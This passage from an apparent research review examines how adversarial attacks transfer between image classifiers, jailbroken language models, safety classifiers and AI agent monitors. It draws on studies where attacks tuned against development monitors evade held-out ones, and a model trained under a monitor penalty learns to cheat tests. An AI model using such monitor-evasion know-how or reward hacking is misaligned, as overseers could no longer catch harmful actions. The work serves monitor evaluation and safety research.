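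The number of source networks mattered even more. When Liu and colleagues built attacks on four networks and tested them on a fifth, the fifth network got at least 94% of the photographs wrong and gave the attacker's chosen label 11% to 46% of the time. They also sent chosen-label attacks to Clarifai, a commercial image service whose models they knew nothing about. By their own judgement, Clarifai gave a label close to the chosen one for 2% of attacks built on a single network and 18% of those built on four. Attacks tuned on several development monitors may likewise transfer much better than attacks tuned on one, so a transfer figure for monitors means little without the number of development monitors.

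A monitor can miss an attack in only one way, so forcing any error is the same as forcing a chosen one. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) likewise found in *Transfer Attacks Revisited* that their two measures of success became identical when they moved from classifying objects to classifying faces as male or female, because there were only two labels.

Liu and colleagues' image results do not settle which of their two transfer rates to expect for attacks on monitors. Any error by the monitor will do, as in the image attacks that transferred at the higher rate. But with 1,000 labels, an altered photograph could be mislabelled in many ways, and each network could make a different error. An attack on a monitor has to make harmful behaviour look harmless, which is as specific a goal as a chosen label.

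With only two labels, errors can still differ in direction, and Mao and colleagues found that the direction matters. Baidu's face classifier mislabelled 11.7% of the altered photographs of men and 6.9% of those of women. For Alibaba's, the figures were 4.9% and 8.2%, so which classifier was more robust depended on the direction of the error. The equivalent errors for a monitor are misses and false alarms, and a transfer rate for one is a poor guide to the other.

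### Predicting a single attack

Average transfer rates do not show which attacks will transfer, and Katzir and Elovici doubted that anyone could predict this. In their experiment with handwritten digits, described earlier, the source and targets differed only in their random starting weights. Even so, an altered digit fooled a target only 8% of the time on average, and made it give the same wrong label as the source only 2% of the time. On small colour photographs, the figures were 36% and 23%. These rates are well below those of Liu and colleagues, probably because the method left each altered image very close to the source's decision boundary, so a slight difference in the target's boundary was enough to make the attack fail.

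They then built matching attacks on two sources that again differed only in their starting weights. The two versions of an attack had the same outcome on a target 80% of the time, but this figure includes many attacks that fooled no target from either source. Among attacks that fooled at least one target, the agreement was 27%. They also tried the digit attacks on random forests, which are classifiers made of many decision trees. Transfer was much higher, at 74%, but how widely an attack worked on neural networks correlated only 0.24 with how widely it worked on random forests.

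Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer is too unpredictable to be much of a threat to real systems, because an attacker who must succeed would not rely on it. That argument does not apply to benchmark builders, who need to know only the share of attacks that transfer. That share can be stable even when individual outcomes are unpredictable. Their results do show that one held-out monitor is too few, because a second, even of the same design, might miss a largely different set of attacks.

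*One Leak Away* (2025) found more encouraging evidence that transfer can be predicted, at least between closely related models. It used the internal representations of a pretrained language model to predict, with about 75% accuracy, whether an attack would work on a fine-tuned version not used to fit the predictor.

### Commercial systems and hardened models

Laboratory experiments usually compare models of similar size trained on the same public data. To test whether the findings hold for commercial services, Mao and colleagues altered 200 photographs in 180 ways each and sent the results to image services run by Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. Google's service got 23% of the altered images wrong, Baidu's 19%, Amazon's 7% and Alibaba's 6%. As defined in the study, these rates include any mistakes the services would have made on the unaltered photographs, so they are not transfer rates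 in the sense used here.

Mao and colleagues found that three rules from laboratory experiments did not hold. Shallower source networks did not reliably produce better attacks, no network design was consistently the best source, and attacks that fooled the source by a wider margin in its raw scores often did no better. They also found that more accurate services were not always safer. The result on shallower networks seems to contradict Demontis and colleagues, who found that attacks developed on flexible models transfer less well. Both may be right, because Mao and colleagues measured complexity by the number of layers and parameters, while Demontis and colleagues measured it by how much a model's loss varies.

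A fourth rule, that chosen labels almost never transfer, held only in part. The services gave the same wrong label as the source model for 3% to 10% of the images. But each service returns several labels with a confidence score for each, and Mao and colleagues counted the wrong label if its score was above a cut-off, even if the right label also appeared. They set the cut-off at 50% for two services and 10% for the other two because the services use confidence scores so differently. Suspicion scores from different companies' monitors are hard to compare for the same reason.

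A developer may also have trained the target to resist attacks. The most reliable defence known for image classifiers is adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on attacked images with their correct labels. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained models as sources and as targets. Each figure below is the targets' average accuracy over 32 pairs of models and 2,000 photographs, so a lower figure means more attacks transferred.

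| | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sources | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained sources | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarial training gave good protection against attacks from ordinary models but very little against attacks from other adversarially trained models. The table understates this contrast because most of the adversarially trained models classify only 57% to 69% of unaltered photographs correctly. Compared with that baseline, attacks from ordinary models lower their accuracy relatively little, while attacks from other adversarially trained models remove most of it.

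Awad and colleagues think adversarially trained models resemble one another because they have learned to use the same broad features. In a picture of an ostrich, one such model relied on the head, body and legs, while its ordinary counterpart relied on feather texture and background. This evidence comes from a handful of pictures. The attacks were also much stronger than those used in training, changing pixel values by up to 16 steps out of 255 rather than 2.

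If the pattern holds for monitors, a monitor trained on known attacks could have a high catch rate on a benchmark built against ordinary monitors and still miss most attacks built against another monitor trained this way. A table that includes only attacks built against ordinary monitors would not show this weakness.

### Language models

Researchers working on language models have mostly studied jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Jailbreaks target the model that answers, not a monitor, but refusing a request is similar to flagging it because both require recognising harm.

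Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, tuned strings of text on small open models and tried them on commercial ones. They reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on PaLM-2, but 2.1% on Claude. The choice of open models may explain the large gap. One of them, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, and Zou and colleagues suggested that the resulting similarity helped the attacks on OpenAI's models.

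Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, later found much less transfer when they repeated the setup of Zou and colleagues on 13 open models. The strings failed on many of the models, as did two newer kinds of attack. How well a model resisted also depended on the type of safety training it had received. By contrast, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reported success rates of 90% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 86% on GPT-4o mini for attacks tuned on a single open model. These results are compatible because they cover different attacks and models, but they rule out any general claim that attacks on language models transfer, or that they don't.

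The clearest negative result comes from image attacks on vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 such models and found partial transfer in only two settings. Attacks partially transferred between models with the same pretraining and starting weights but slightly different later training data, and between snapshots of one model at different points in its training. Building attacks on several models that closely resembled the target improved transfer considerably. The researchers also found that attacks did not transfer between models with the same starting weights when one was trained in a single stage and the other in two. For monitors, this would mean that an attack is more likely to keep working after a small update than after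 the monitor is replaced.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested the idea of resemblance directly. They ran a fixed set of 10,329 attacks, which they had not tuned on any of the models under test, on 20 open models from three families, and collected ten answers to each attack. To measure how alike two models were, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded, for each prompt, which 100 others lay closest to it in the model's internal representation. These links between neighbouring prompts form a network for each model, and

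similarity = links found in both networks ÷ links found in either

Angell and colleagues then measured how well an attack's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target, for each of the 380 ordered pairs of models. Strength was the average harmfulness score of the model's ten answers, and an attack succeeded if the highest-scoring answer reached at least 0.5. Strength tended to predict success better when the two models were more similar, especially among models with at least 14 billion parameters. No very similar pair showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. When the researchers trained one model to resemble another, transfer between the two rose, which suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer.

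Their measure depends on how the attacks rank, not on how many succeed. A target that resisted 99% of them could still show near-perfect transfer if the 1% that worked were also the strongest on the source. So the items in a fixed benchmark that were hardest for an old monitor may also be the hardest for a similar new monitor, even if the new one catches nearly all of them.

How an experimenter defines success can change the measured transfer rate. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) built attacks on each of four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models, and ran them on all four. An attack drew a harmful answer from the generation it was built on 12.3% to 33.7% of the time, but from the others only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. Models often failed to refuse without giving a harmful answer. Gemma 1 failed to refuse 49% to 52% of the attacks built on other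 generations, Gemma 3 44% to 46%, and Gemma 4 14% to 18%. The first version of the paper reported these failures to refuse as the transfer rate, which made transfer look several times higher.

METR's rule of counting only completed side tasks guards against the same mistake in monitor tests. The four generations also provide rare evidence of how attacks transfer across successive versions of one product. Gemma 4 was the hardest target for attacks from every other generation, but Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable of the four, so robustness had not risen steadily.

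### Safety classifiers

Safety classifiers, which only flag harmful content, are closer to monitors than chat models are. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) built attacks on four small classifiers of toxic text and tried them on Llama Guard 2, a larger safety classifier from Meta. It counted an attack as transferring if it had caused an error in the classifier it was built on, and Llama Guard 2 classified the original text correctly but the altered text incorrectly. On Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments, 1.8% to 3.1% of attacks transferred. On ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful and harmless statements about groups of people, 8% to 15% did.

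The low figure for Jigsaw is almost useless as a measure of robustness. Llama Guard 2's definition of unsafe content does not cover ordinary rudeness, and it recognised only about 6.5% of Jigsaw's toxic comments before anyone altered them. Only attacks on those comments could count as transfers, because the model already missed the rest. Counting only new errors can therefore make a weak target look robust, which is the opposite of the distortion caused by leaving out the untuned baseline.

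On ToxiGen, where Llama Guard 2 did recognise much of the harm, the transfer rate for toxic statements was 31% to 42%. The overall rate was only 8% to 15%, so attacks meant to cause false alarms on harmless statements must have transferred much less often. False alarms also transferred poorly between four image-and-text safety classifiers. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) caused false alarms on 75.6% to 85.9% of harmless images in the classifier they attacked, but on only 0.7% to 3.7% in the others. They attribute this difference to the classifiers' different image encoders.

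The Llama Guard 2 result deserves more weight than most in this literature because both source and target classify text as harmful or not. The transfer rate of 31% to 42% on the toxic statements is well above zero but far below the near-total transfer in the image tables. However, the result covers only one target, and the sources are an older and much smaller kind of model than the language models that now monitor agents.

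### Applying the design to agent monitors

The source-by-target table suits monitors well. An experimenter could tune attacks on each of five monitors, set all five to the same false-positive rate, and score every set of attacks on every monitor. A sixth row, for untuned versions of the attacks, would give each monitor's baseline. Using several sources and targets would show whether a monitor resists attacks in general or merely differs from a particular source, which testing a single pair could not. Including a monitor trained on known attacks, as both source and target, would test whether the pattern that Awad and colleagues found also holds for monitors.

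Transfer rates measured on image classifiers and jailbreaks are much harder to apply to agent monitors than the design of the experiments. Most of those attacks are small changes to pixels or odd strings of text, while an attack on an agent monitor is a record of plausible behaviour that does harm. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) describe malicious software as hard to edit, and transcripts are hard to edit for the same reason. Replacing a command that writes a file with one that reads it, for example, changes a single item but also changes what the program does.

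A jailbreak also has to do more than an attack on a monitor, because it must both stop the target from refusing and get a harmful answer out of it. An attack on a monitor only has to keep the monitor from flagging harm that an agent has already done or is about to do. The Gemma results suggest that this difference could be large, because attacks that rarely drew harmful answers from a new model often avoided a refusal. Mosafer (2026), in *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space*, found a similar split among small language models, where attack strings worked only on the model they were tuned on, but a monitor's failure to raise an alarm partly carried over. Jailbreak studies may therefore understate how well attacks on monitors transfer.

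Most of the tables also don't report a false-positive rate or anything similar, so a chat model that refused every request would look perfectly robust. Apart from the Gemma study, the experiments mostly compare models from about the same time, so they offer little evidence on whether attacks tuned on today's monitors will get past more capable ones.

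## Tests of agent monitors that the attacks never saw

Two 2026 studies measured how well attacks transfer between monitors of AI agents. One tested a large set of attacks in a single environment on seventeen held-out monitors, meaning monitors that weren't used to tune the attacks. The other used only one held-out monitor, but tested three ways of tuning attacks and two environments. In both studies, some attacks got past held-out monitors, though the number that did varied widely.

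### Seventeen held-out monitors

*MonitoringBench* (Jotautaitė, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,644 attacks collected in BashArena, a test environment for coding agents. Each attack records a run in which an agent completed one of four harmful side tasks along with its ordinary work. Three monitors gave feedback while the researchers built the attacks: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano. The researchers then tested the attacks on ten held-out monitors that read the whole transcript and seven that judge one step at a time.

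They kept a tuned version of an attack if it lowered the suspicion score of at least two of the three development monitors. This filter is loose because, if scores vary at random between readings, a change with no real effect will lower each score, and so pass the filter, up to half the time. Choosing attacks by noisy scores can also make the development monitors look slightly worse than they are. This doesn't affect the held-out monitors, since their scores weren't used to choose attacks. Requiring lower scores from two monitors probably also helps the attacks transfer. Liu and colleagues' image attacks transferred much better when they built them on four networks instead of one.

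For the monitors that read whole transcripts, the researchers set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of harmless BashArena runs. For the step-by-step monitors, they set it to flag 1% of individual actions, which is a much looser standard for a whole run. Harmless runs in this environment average 24.4 steps (Kucukkurt and Elasky, 2026, *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench*), so about 22% of them would contain at least one false alarm if false alarms at each step were independent. The true figure is probably lower because false alarms tend to cluster in the same runs, but the catch rates of the two kinds of monitor are still not comparable.

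Tuning the attacks lowered every monitor's catch rate, whichever source the attacks came from. In the best-known result, Opus 4.5 caught 94.9% of the untuned attacks from a Claude model and 60.3% of the hardest tuned attacks, which came from a different source. The drop of 34.6 points is therefore not due to tuning alone.

A cleaner comparison uses attacks from one source, before and after tuning. The catch rate of GPT-5, a development monitor, fell from 60.2% to 19.5%. That of GPT-5.1 Codex, which was held out, fell from 69.9% to 49.8%. In terms of misses, the transfer figure is therefore

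transfer = (69.9 − 49.8) ÷ (60.2 − 19.5) = 20.1 ÷ 40.7 ≈ 0.49

About half the gain carried over. Measuring in d′ gives nearly the same result: d′ fell by 1.12 for GPT-5 and by 0.53 for GPT-5.1 Codex, a ratio of 0.47.

This figure is only a rough guide because GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 Codex are different models. GPT-5.1 Codex caught more of the untuned attacks, and its detection rate might have fallen less than GPT-5's even if the attacks had been tuned on its feedback too. Measuring the effect of holding a monitor out would require tuning the attacks twice, once with that monitor's feedback and once without it, and comparing its miss rates on the two sets.

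### Stronger monitors catch more, but tuning can cost them more

Jotautaitė and colleagues found that more capable monitors generally caught more attacks. Across the whole benchmark, Opus 4.5 caught roughly 70% of attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and GPT-5 caught between 31% and 53%, and weaker monitors caught far fewer.

A strong monitor can catch more tuned attacks than a weak one and still lose more of its catch rate to tuning, so a high catch rate on tuned attacks does not imply low transfer. The largest drops from tuning, about 40 points, were among the stronger monitors. Weak monitors could not drop as far, since one that catches only 15% of untuned attacks can lose at most 15 points.

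Opus 4.5 ranked first even though it was a development monitor, which should have lowered its score. GPT-5's rank is harder to interpret because the researchers used it for extra feedback while building some of the attacks. Its score on the whole benchmark is therefore probably lower than if it had been held out.

General capability does not explain all the differences between monitors either. An earlier version of the benchmark, *Better Attacks for Better Monitors*, had 429 attacks, all on one side task. On its hard set, Opus 4.5 caught 71% of attacks and GPT-5 caught 11%. Both were their companies' leading models in the second half of 2025, and few other tests from that time would have shown a 60-point gap between them.

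Part of the reason appears to be how GPT-5 assigned scores. The researchers had three language models judge why five monitors missed attacks, and took the majority verdict. GPT-5 had detected the attack but scored it below the threshold in 82% of its misses, and had detected nothing in only 10%. Opus 4.5 mostly detected the suspicious actions but accepted an innocent explanation for them. GPT-5.1 Codex often detected individual steps without connecting them, and Sonnet 4.0 mostly detected nothing. The three judges agreed only moderately, so the percentages are rough.

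These causes help answer the earlier question of whether tuned attacks exploit weaknesses in monitors or leave too little evidence for any reader. GPT-5 noticed something in about nine out of ten of the attacks it missed, so most of those transcripts contained evidence. Because the causes vary, the attacks probably don't all exploit one flaw that every monitor shares.

Attacks from two of the benchmark's several sources transferred less evenly than others. They were harder than the baseline for strong and middling monitors to catch, but sometimes easier for weak ones. The researchers attribute this to the wider mix of attacks from these sources, which included some fairly obvious ones. A developer who measured transfer only on weak monitors could therefore conclude that the extra work had not improved these attacks, even though it had made them considerably harder for stronger monitors to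 catch.

These results come from one environment and four side tasks. Many of the 2,644 attacks are tuned versions of others, so there are fewer distinct attacks. The researchers gave every monitor the same prompt, although they found that some models are more sensitive to the prompt than others. They also report that monitors deployed by AI companies do better on the benchmark. The thresholds might flag more or less than 1% of real work.

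### One held-out monitor and three ways of tuning

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) presented the second study, *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026), in a post on November 23, 2026. The study tested a monitor that OpenAI formerly used in production. The monitor runs on GPT-5.4 with a prompt OpenAI supplied, and reads the whole transcript, including the agent's reasoning.

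GPT-5.4 gave no feedback at any stage. The main development monitor was Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model from Alibaba, with the same prompt. The researchers used 30 pairings of an ordinary task and a harmful side task, all in Infrastructure as Code, an environment where agents configure cloud services. They counted misses only among runs in which the agent completed the side task.

Attacks were tuned by three methods, labelled A, B and C in the table. The table gives miss rates before tuning and at the heaviest level of tuning, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column is the transfer figure calculated from those rates.

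| Method | GPT-5.4 (held out), untuned | GPT-5.4, tuned | Qwen (development), untuned | Qwen, tuned | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% (0.0–1.9) | 6.4% (2.6–11.1) | 2.5% (0.0–6.9) | 11.1% (6.6–16.3) | 0.7 |
| B | 0.5% (0.0–1.9) | 20.8% (12.5–29.6) | 2.5% (0.0–6.6) | 20.4% (13.7–27.7) | 1.1 |
| C | 0.3% (0.0–1.7) | 22.7% (10.3–36.7) | 0.0% | 16.0% (5.8–28.0) | 1.4 |

Method C did slightly better against GPT-5.4 one level earlier, at 23.0%. GPT-5.4 almost never missed an untuned attack, so tuning against other monitors caused nearly all of its misses on the tuned ones. Testing it only on untuned attacks would have given an estimated miss rate of 0.5% or less.

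The transfer figures for B and C are above 1, but the intervals are too wide to conclude that tuning helped more against the held-out monitor than against Qwen. A rough calculation that treats the two monitors' errors as independent gives a range of about 0.25 to 1.9 for A, 0.6 to 2.1 for B and 0.6 to 3.5 for C. All three ranges include 1 and exclude zero.

The two monitors may also have had different false-positive rates, because Griffin and colleagues used the same cut-off for both instead of matching the rates. They counted an attack as missed if the monitor rated its severity below 2.

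Using the fall in d′ avoids part of this problem, because a monitor's false-positive rate cancels out when the d′ for tuned attacks is subtracted from the d′ for untuned ones, as long as its threshold stays the same. With Method A, d′ fell by about 1.05 for GPT-5.4 and 0.74 for Qwen, so transfer is about 1.4 by this measure but 0.7 by misses. GPT-5.4's scores started much further from its threshold, so they had to fall further before it missed anything. However, its untuned miss rate of 0.5% is less than one missed attack. If the true rate were 1.9%, the top of the interval, transfer by d′ would be only about 0.75.

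### More tuning, and what it gained

Over four levels of tuning with Method B, GPT-5.4's miss rate rose from 0.5% to 5.1%, 11.6%, 20.4% and finally 20.8%. Qwen's rose from 2.5% to 5.1%, 9.6%, 13.8% and 20.4%. The last level added almost seven points to Qwen's miss rate but only 0.4 points to that of GPT-5.4, the held-out monitor. With Method C, the last level added 1.7 points to Qwen's miss rate and none to GPT-5.4's.

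One would expect this levelling off if light tuning finds weaknesses that monitors share and heavy tuning increasingly fits the quirks of the development monitor. Demontis and colleagues' results on flexible image classifiers suggest the same. But the intervals around these miss rates are 14 to 26 points wide at the last two levels, so the levelling off could be due to chance. Method A shows no sign of levelling off, since most of its gain against GPT-5.4 came in the second of its two rounds.

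Some of the early gain may also have come from removing accidental giveaways. The researchers' method of producing attacks sometimes left traces in the transcript that would make almost any monitor suspicious but that a real misaligned agent might not leave. Removing these traces should help the attacks against every monitor, so measured transfer would be high even if the monitors shared no particular weakness.

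Miss rates also vary widely between side tasks, which the averages don't show. The results depend on five of the six side tasks, because agents hardly ever completed the sixth. With Method C, GPT-5.4 missed 74% of attacks on one side task and 45% on another, but between 0% and 2% on the remaining three. With Method B, it missed none on the side task where Method C did best, and between 17% and 33% on each of the other four. Adding or dropping a single side task could therefore change the overall miss rate considerably and change which method looks stronger.

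The confidence intervals account for this clustering, which makes them much wider. Method C's 23.0% comes from 100 attacks, but its interval is about as wide as 40 independent attacks would give. Even so, the intervals are based on five side tasks, so they are weak evidence about side tasks of other kinds.

Counting only completed side tasks could also inflate the miss rate, because a flagged attack drops out of the count if the agent fails at the side task. When the researchers added these flagged failures to the total, Method A's miss rate fell from 6.4% to 5.4% and Method B's from 20.8% to 17.5%, so most of the effect remained.

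### The same methods in a second environment

Griffin and colleagues also tested attacks in LinuxArena, where agents work on software. They had tuned Methods A and B only in the cloud environment, but they tuned Method C again in LinuxArena, still without feedback from GPT-5.4. The tuned figures below are for the level of tuning that worked best against each monitor.

| Method | GPT-5.4, untuned | GPT-5.4, tuned | Qwen, untuned | Qwen, tuned |
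|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, tuned in the cloud environment | 0.0% | 0.2% (0.0–1.1) | 12.3% (6.3–19.1) | 36.8% (28.8–45.7) |
| B, tuned in the cloud environment | 0.0% | 0.7% (0.0–2.2) | 12.3% (6.5–18.9) | 34.5% (25.5–44.2) |
| C, tuned in LinuxArena | 0.0% | 16.2% (9.4–23.6) | 10.4% (6.1–15.5) | 27.9% (20.5–36.0) |

With Methods A and B, the gain against GPT-5.4 almost disappeared, while Qwen missed about a third of the attacks. Transfer from Qwen to GPT-5.4 was about 0.01 for A and 0.03 for B, compared with 0.7 and 1.1 in the cloud environment. Transfer between two monitors can therefore depend heavily on the environment, so a figure measured in one setting could be badly wrong in another.

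Qwen missed more of the tuned attacks in LinuxArena than in the cloud environment where the researchers had tuned them, mostly because it was already missing more attacks there before the tuning. It missed 12.3% of untuned attacks in LinuxArena, so many others were close to its threshold, and a small drop in their scores was enough to take them below it. Method A lowered Qwen's d′ by 0.74 in the cloud environment and 0.82 in LinuxArena. Method B, at the level that produced the 34.5%, lowered it by 0.87 and 0.76. The tuning seems to have weakened Qwen about equally in both environments, although at Method B's final level the drops were 1.13 and 0.64.

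The same reasoning may explain part of GPT-5.4's result. If it missed only one in 10,000 untuned attacks in LinuxArena, and Method A lowered its d′ by 1.05, as in the cloud environment, its miss rate would rise to only 0.4%, well within the measured interval. The attacks would then have transferred as well as they did in the cloud environment, but GPT-5.4 would still have caught nearly all of them because its miss rate started so low.

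Method B is harder to explain. It lowered GPT-5.4's d′ by 1.76 in the cloud environment, which would raise the miss rate to about 2.5%, but the measured rate at the same level of tuning was 0.2%, with an interval of 0.0% to 1.0%. Either GPT-5.4 had an even larger margin or the attacks lost some of their effect. These calculations also rely on the far tails of the bell curve, where it is least reliable. Published suspicion scores would settle the question, because they would show whether tuning lowered the scores GPT-5.4 gave the attacks, even those it still flagged.

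A miss rate of 0.0% is also less certain than it looks. Griffin and colleagues calculate their intervals by resampling the data, and if the data contain no misses, no resample will contain one either. The interval for GPT-5.4 on untuned attacks is therefore 0.0% to 0.0%. One of the two untuned sets had about 125 completed attacks, and even if a monitor missed none of 125 independent attacks, its true miss rate could be as high as 2.4%.

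GPT-5.4 missed 16.2% of Method C's attacks in LinuxArena, nearly all on one side task, and transfer from Qwen was about 0.9. This rules out the simplest explanation, that GPT-5.4 cannot be fooled in LinuxArena. Attacks tuned on other monitors can get past it there if they are also tuned in LinuxArena. But Method C was also the strongest method in the cloud environment, and Griffin and colleagues did not test Method A or B with tuning in LinuxArena, so the method itself may explain some of the difference.

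### Capability or model family

Both studies found that tuning attacks on some monitors raises the miss rates of others, even monitors more capable than some of those used for tuning. Jotautaitė and colleagues used the small GPT-5 Nano as one of their three development monitors, and Griffin and colleagues regard Qwen 3.8 27B as less capable than GPT-5.4.

About half carried over to unseen monitors in BashArena and roughly all in the cloud environment, but this difference may not mean much. GPT-5.1 Codex caught 70% of untuned attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, while GPT-5.4 caught more than 99% at a false-positive rate that Griffin and colleagues did not match to Qwen's. The attacks, tuning methods and development monitors also differed.

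It is also unclear whether a held-out monitor does well because it is capable or because it comes from a different family than the development monitors. In MonitoringBench, GPT-5.1 Codex and the two Sonnet models come from companies whose models also gave feedback. If the attacks exploited weaknesses common to those companies' models, these monitors would have them too. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how the attacks would do against an equally capable monitor from a third company.

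Qwen and GPT-5.4, the monitors in Griffin and colleagues' main comparison, come from different model families, but they also differ in capability. The researchers used mainly Qwen as the development monitor for Method A. For Method B, they started with Qwen and later switched to GPT-5.6 Luna, which is from OpenAI, like GPT-5.4. Method A raised GPT-5.4's miss rate to 6.4%, while Method B raised it to 20.8%. Feedback from a model in the same family as GPT-5.4 may have helped Method B, or Method B may simply be stronger.

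A monitor's score may also depend on which family of models wrote the attacks. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, reports that monitors were up to five times more likely to approve an action when it was presented as their own previous step. Claude models wrote the attacks in MonitoringBench, and its creators warn that this could bias the scores of Claude monitors. If Claude monitors are lenient towards text by Claude models, Opus 4.5 would have an even larger lead on attacks by other models.

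In the cloud environment, the miss rates differ in the same direction. A Qwen model wrote Method A's attacks, and Qwen missed more of them than GPT-5.4 did. An OpenAI model rewrote the attacks for Method C, and GPT-5.4 missed more of those than Qwen did. This is weak evidence because the intervals overlap in both cases and the two methods differ in many other ways. To separate the effects of model family and capability, an experimenter would need held-out monitors from several companies, matched so that they catch equal shares of the untuned attacks at the same false-positive rate, as well as stronger and weaker monitors from each company.

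## Training a model against one monitor and checking the others

A developer can also train the monitored model itself, penalizing it whenever the monitor rates its work as suspicious. Other monitors score the same work, but their scores aren't used in training. If these monitors also become less accurate, the model has learned something that misleads monitors it wasn't trained against. Researchers call this feedback spillover. It matters because developers may want to train against some monitors and keep others in reserve to check the result.

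Attack tuning changes only the attacks, not the harmless examples, so at a fixed threshold it can increase only misses. Training a model can also cause false alarms, because the model produces both the harmful and the harmless examples. The baseline is a control run in which the model trains on the same task without a penalty.

### The Aether experiments

In July 2026, Aether Research, an AI safety group, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on short programming problems. The model earned reward for a solution that passed a single visible test, so it could cheat by passing the test without solving the problem. Cheating earned more reward, because the model passed only about 60% of the tests in runs where it didn't cheat. In most runs, the model also lost reward in proportion to the suspicion score that one chosen monitor gave its answer.

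Aether used two language models as monitors and measured them by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful example gets a higher suspicion score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On example cheats, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku had an AUROC of 0.90 and DeepSeek-chat, the stronger monitor, had 0.99. If the harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width, the centers of the two curves are about 1.8 standard deviations apart for Haiku and 3.3 for DeepSeek-chat (a measure called d′). At a 5% false-positive rate, the monitors would then catch 57% and 95% of cheats. Aether tested two versions of each monitor, one that read only the answer and one that also read the model's written reasoning.

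Aether had also trained two probes, one on honest and cheating solutions to these same problems and the other on different material. Both probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. Any change in their scores therefore came from changes in the text, not inside the trained model. If a developer ran a probe on the trained model itself, both kinds of change would affect its scores.

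### Evaded or degraded

Aether distinguished two ways a monitor can get worse, either of which can happen without the other. A monitor is evaded when harmful examples score lower than before, and degraded when the scores of harmful and harmless examples move closer together, which lowers d′.

The difference matters when a developer resets the threshold. The table shows a hypothetical monitor with a d′ of 3.75 and a threshold that flags 5% of harmless examples. Training then shifts one or both groups of scores by 2.5 standard deviations.

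| | Catch rate, old threshold | False-positive rate, old threshold | Catch rate after resetting to 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 98% | 5% | 98% |
| Evaded only: all scores fall | 35% | under 0.01% | 98% |
| Degraded only: harmless scores rise | 98% | 80% | 35% |
| Both: only harmful scores fall | 35% | 5% | 35% |

If all scores fall by the same amount, a lower threshold restores the original catch rate. But once the scores for behavior the monitor should flag overlap with the scores for behavior it shouldn't, no threshold can separate the two as well as before.

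In one of Aether's runs, training degraded a held-out monitor without teaching the model to evade it. The model trained against the weak monitor that read both reasoning and answers, while the strong monitor with the same inputs was held out. The strong monitor's d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and its AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810, which means it ranked an honest answer above a cheat in about one pair in five, up from about one in 250. It still gave the cheats high scores, but it now gave high scores to honest answers too, because the trained model had picked up writing habits that appeared in both.

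The weak monitors failed differently from the strong one in the same run. Their average score for cheats fell to about zero, and so did their d′. A developer watching only the number of alarms would have seen the weak monitors stop raising them, which looks like success. The strong monitor would have started flagging honest work, which at least gives someone a reason to investigate. The probes also lost all ability to tell cheats from honest answers, because they scored nearly everything as suspicious.

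Across all the runs, the monitors' scores for cheats moved together more than their d′ values did. Aether tentatively concluded that training is more likely to evade a held-out monitor than to degrade it, in which case resetting thresholds could repair many monitors. But resetting a monitor's threshold requires examples from the trained model that have been shown to be harmless without relying on that monitor. Extra tests can show this for a programming problem, but most agent work has no such tests, and any cheats mistakenly included in the sample can push the threshold too high.

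### Which monitors affected which

The model rarely evaded the strong monitor. It tried cheating under that monitor mainly when the penalty was very low, and the few cheats that lowered the monitor's score often lowered it only from 1.0 to 0.9, which is still high enough to be flagged at most thresholds. But whatever lowered the strong monitor's score lowered the weak monitors' scores at least as much. A model that learned to evade one version of the weak monitor usually evaded the other version too, but lowered the strong monitors' scores much less.

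One would expect this if a weak monitor has quirks that a stronger one lacks, while a cheat that looks less suspicious to a strong monitor contains less evidence. It also suggests that a weaker monitor kept in reserve is a poor check on a model trained against the best available one. However, Aether estimated the effect from small changes in the strong monitor's scores, so it is an extrapolation to say that a model that completely fooled the strong monitor would also fool the other five.

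Text monitors and probes affected each other less regularly:

- Training against text monitors lowered the probes' scores for cheats slightly. In one example that Aether gives, a fall of 0.1 in a weak monitor's average score goes with a fall of about 0.01 in a probe's.
- Training against the weak monitors also seemed to lower the probes' d′.
- Training against a probe lowered the d′ of every text monitor substantially, perhaps more than that of the other probe, though it less often made cheats look innocent to them.
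- Training against the strong text monitor seemed to make most other monitors better at telling cheats from honest answers.

Most monitors degraded slightly even in the control runs, probably because the model's answers changed as it learned to cheat. Without the control runs, some of that decline would have looked like spillover.

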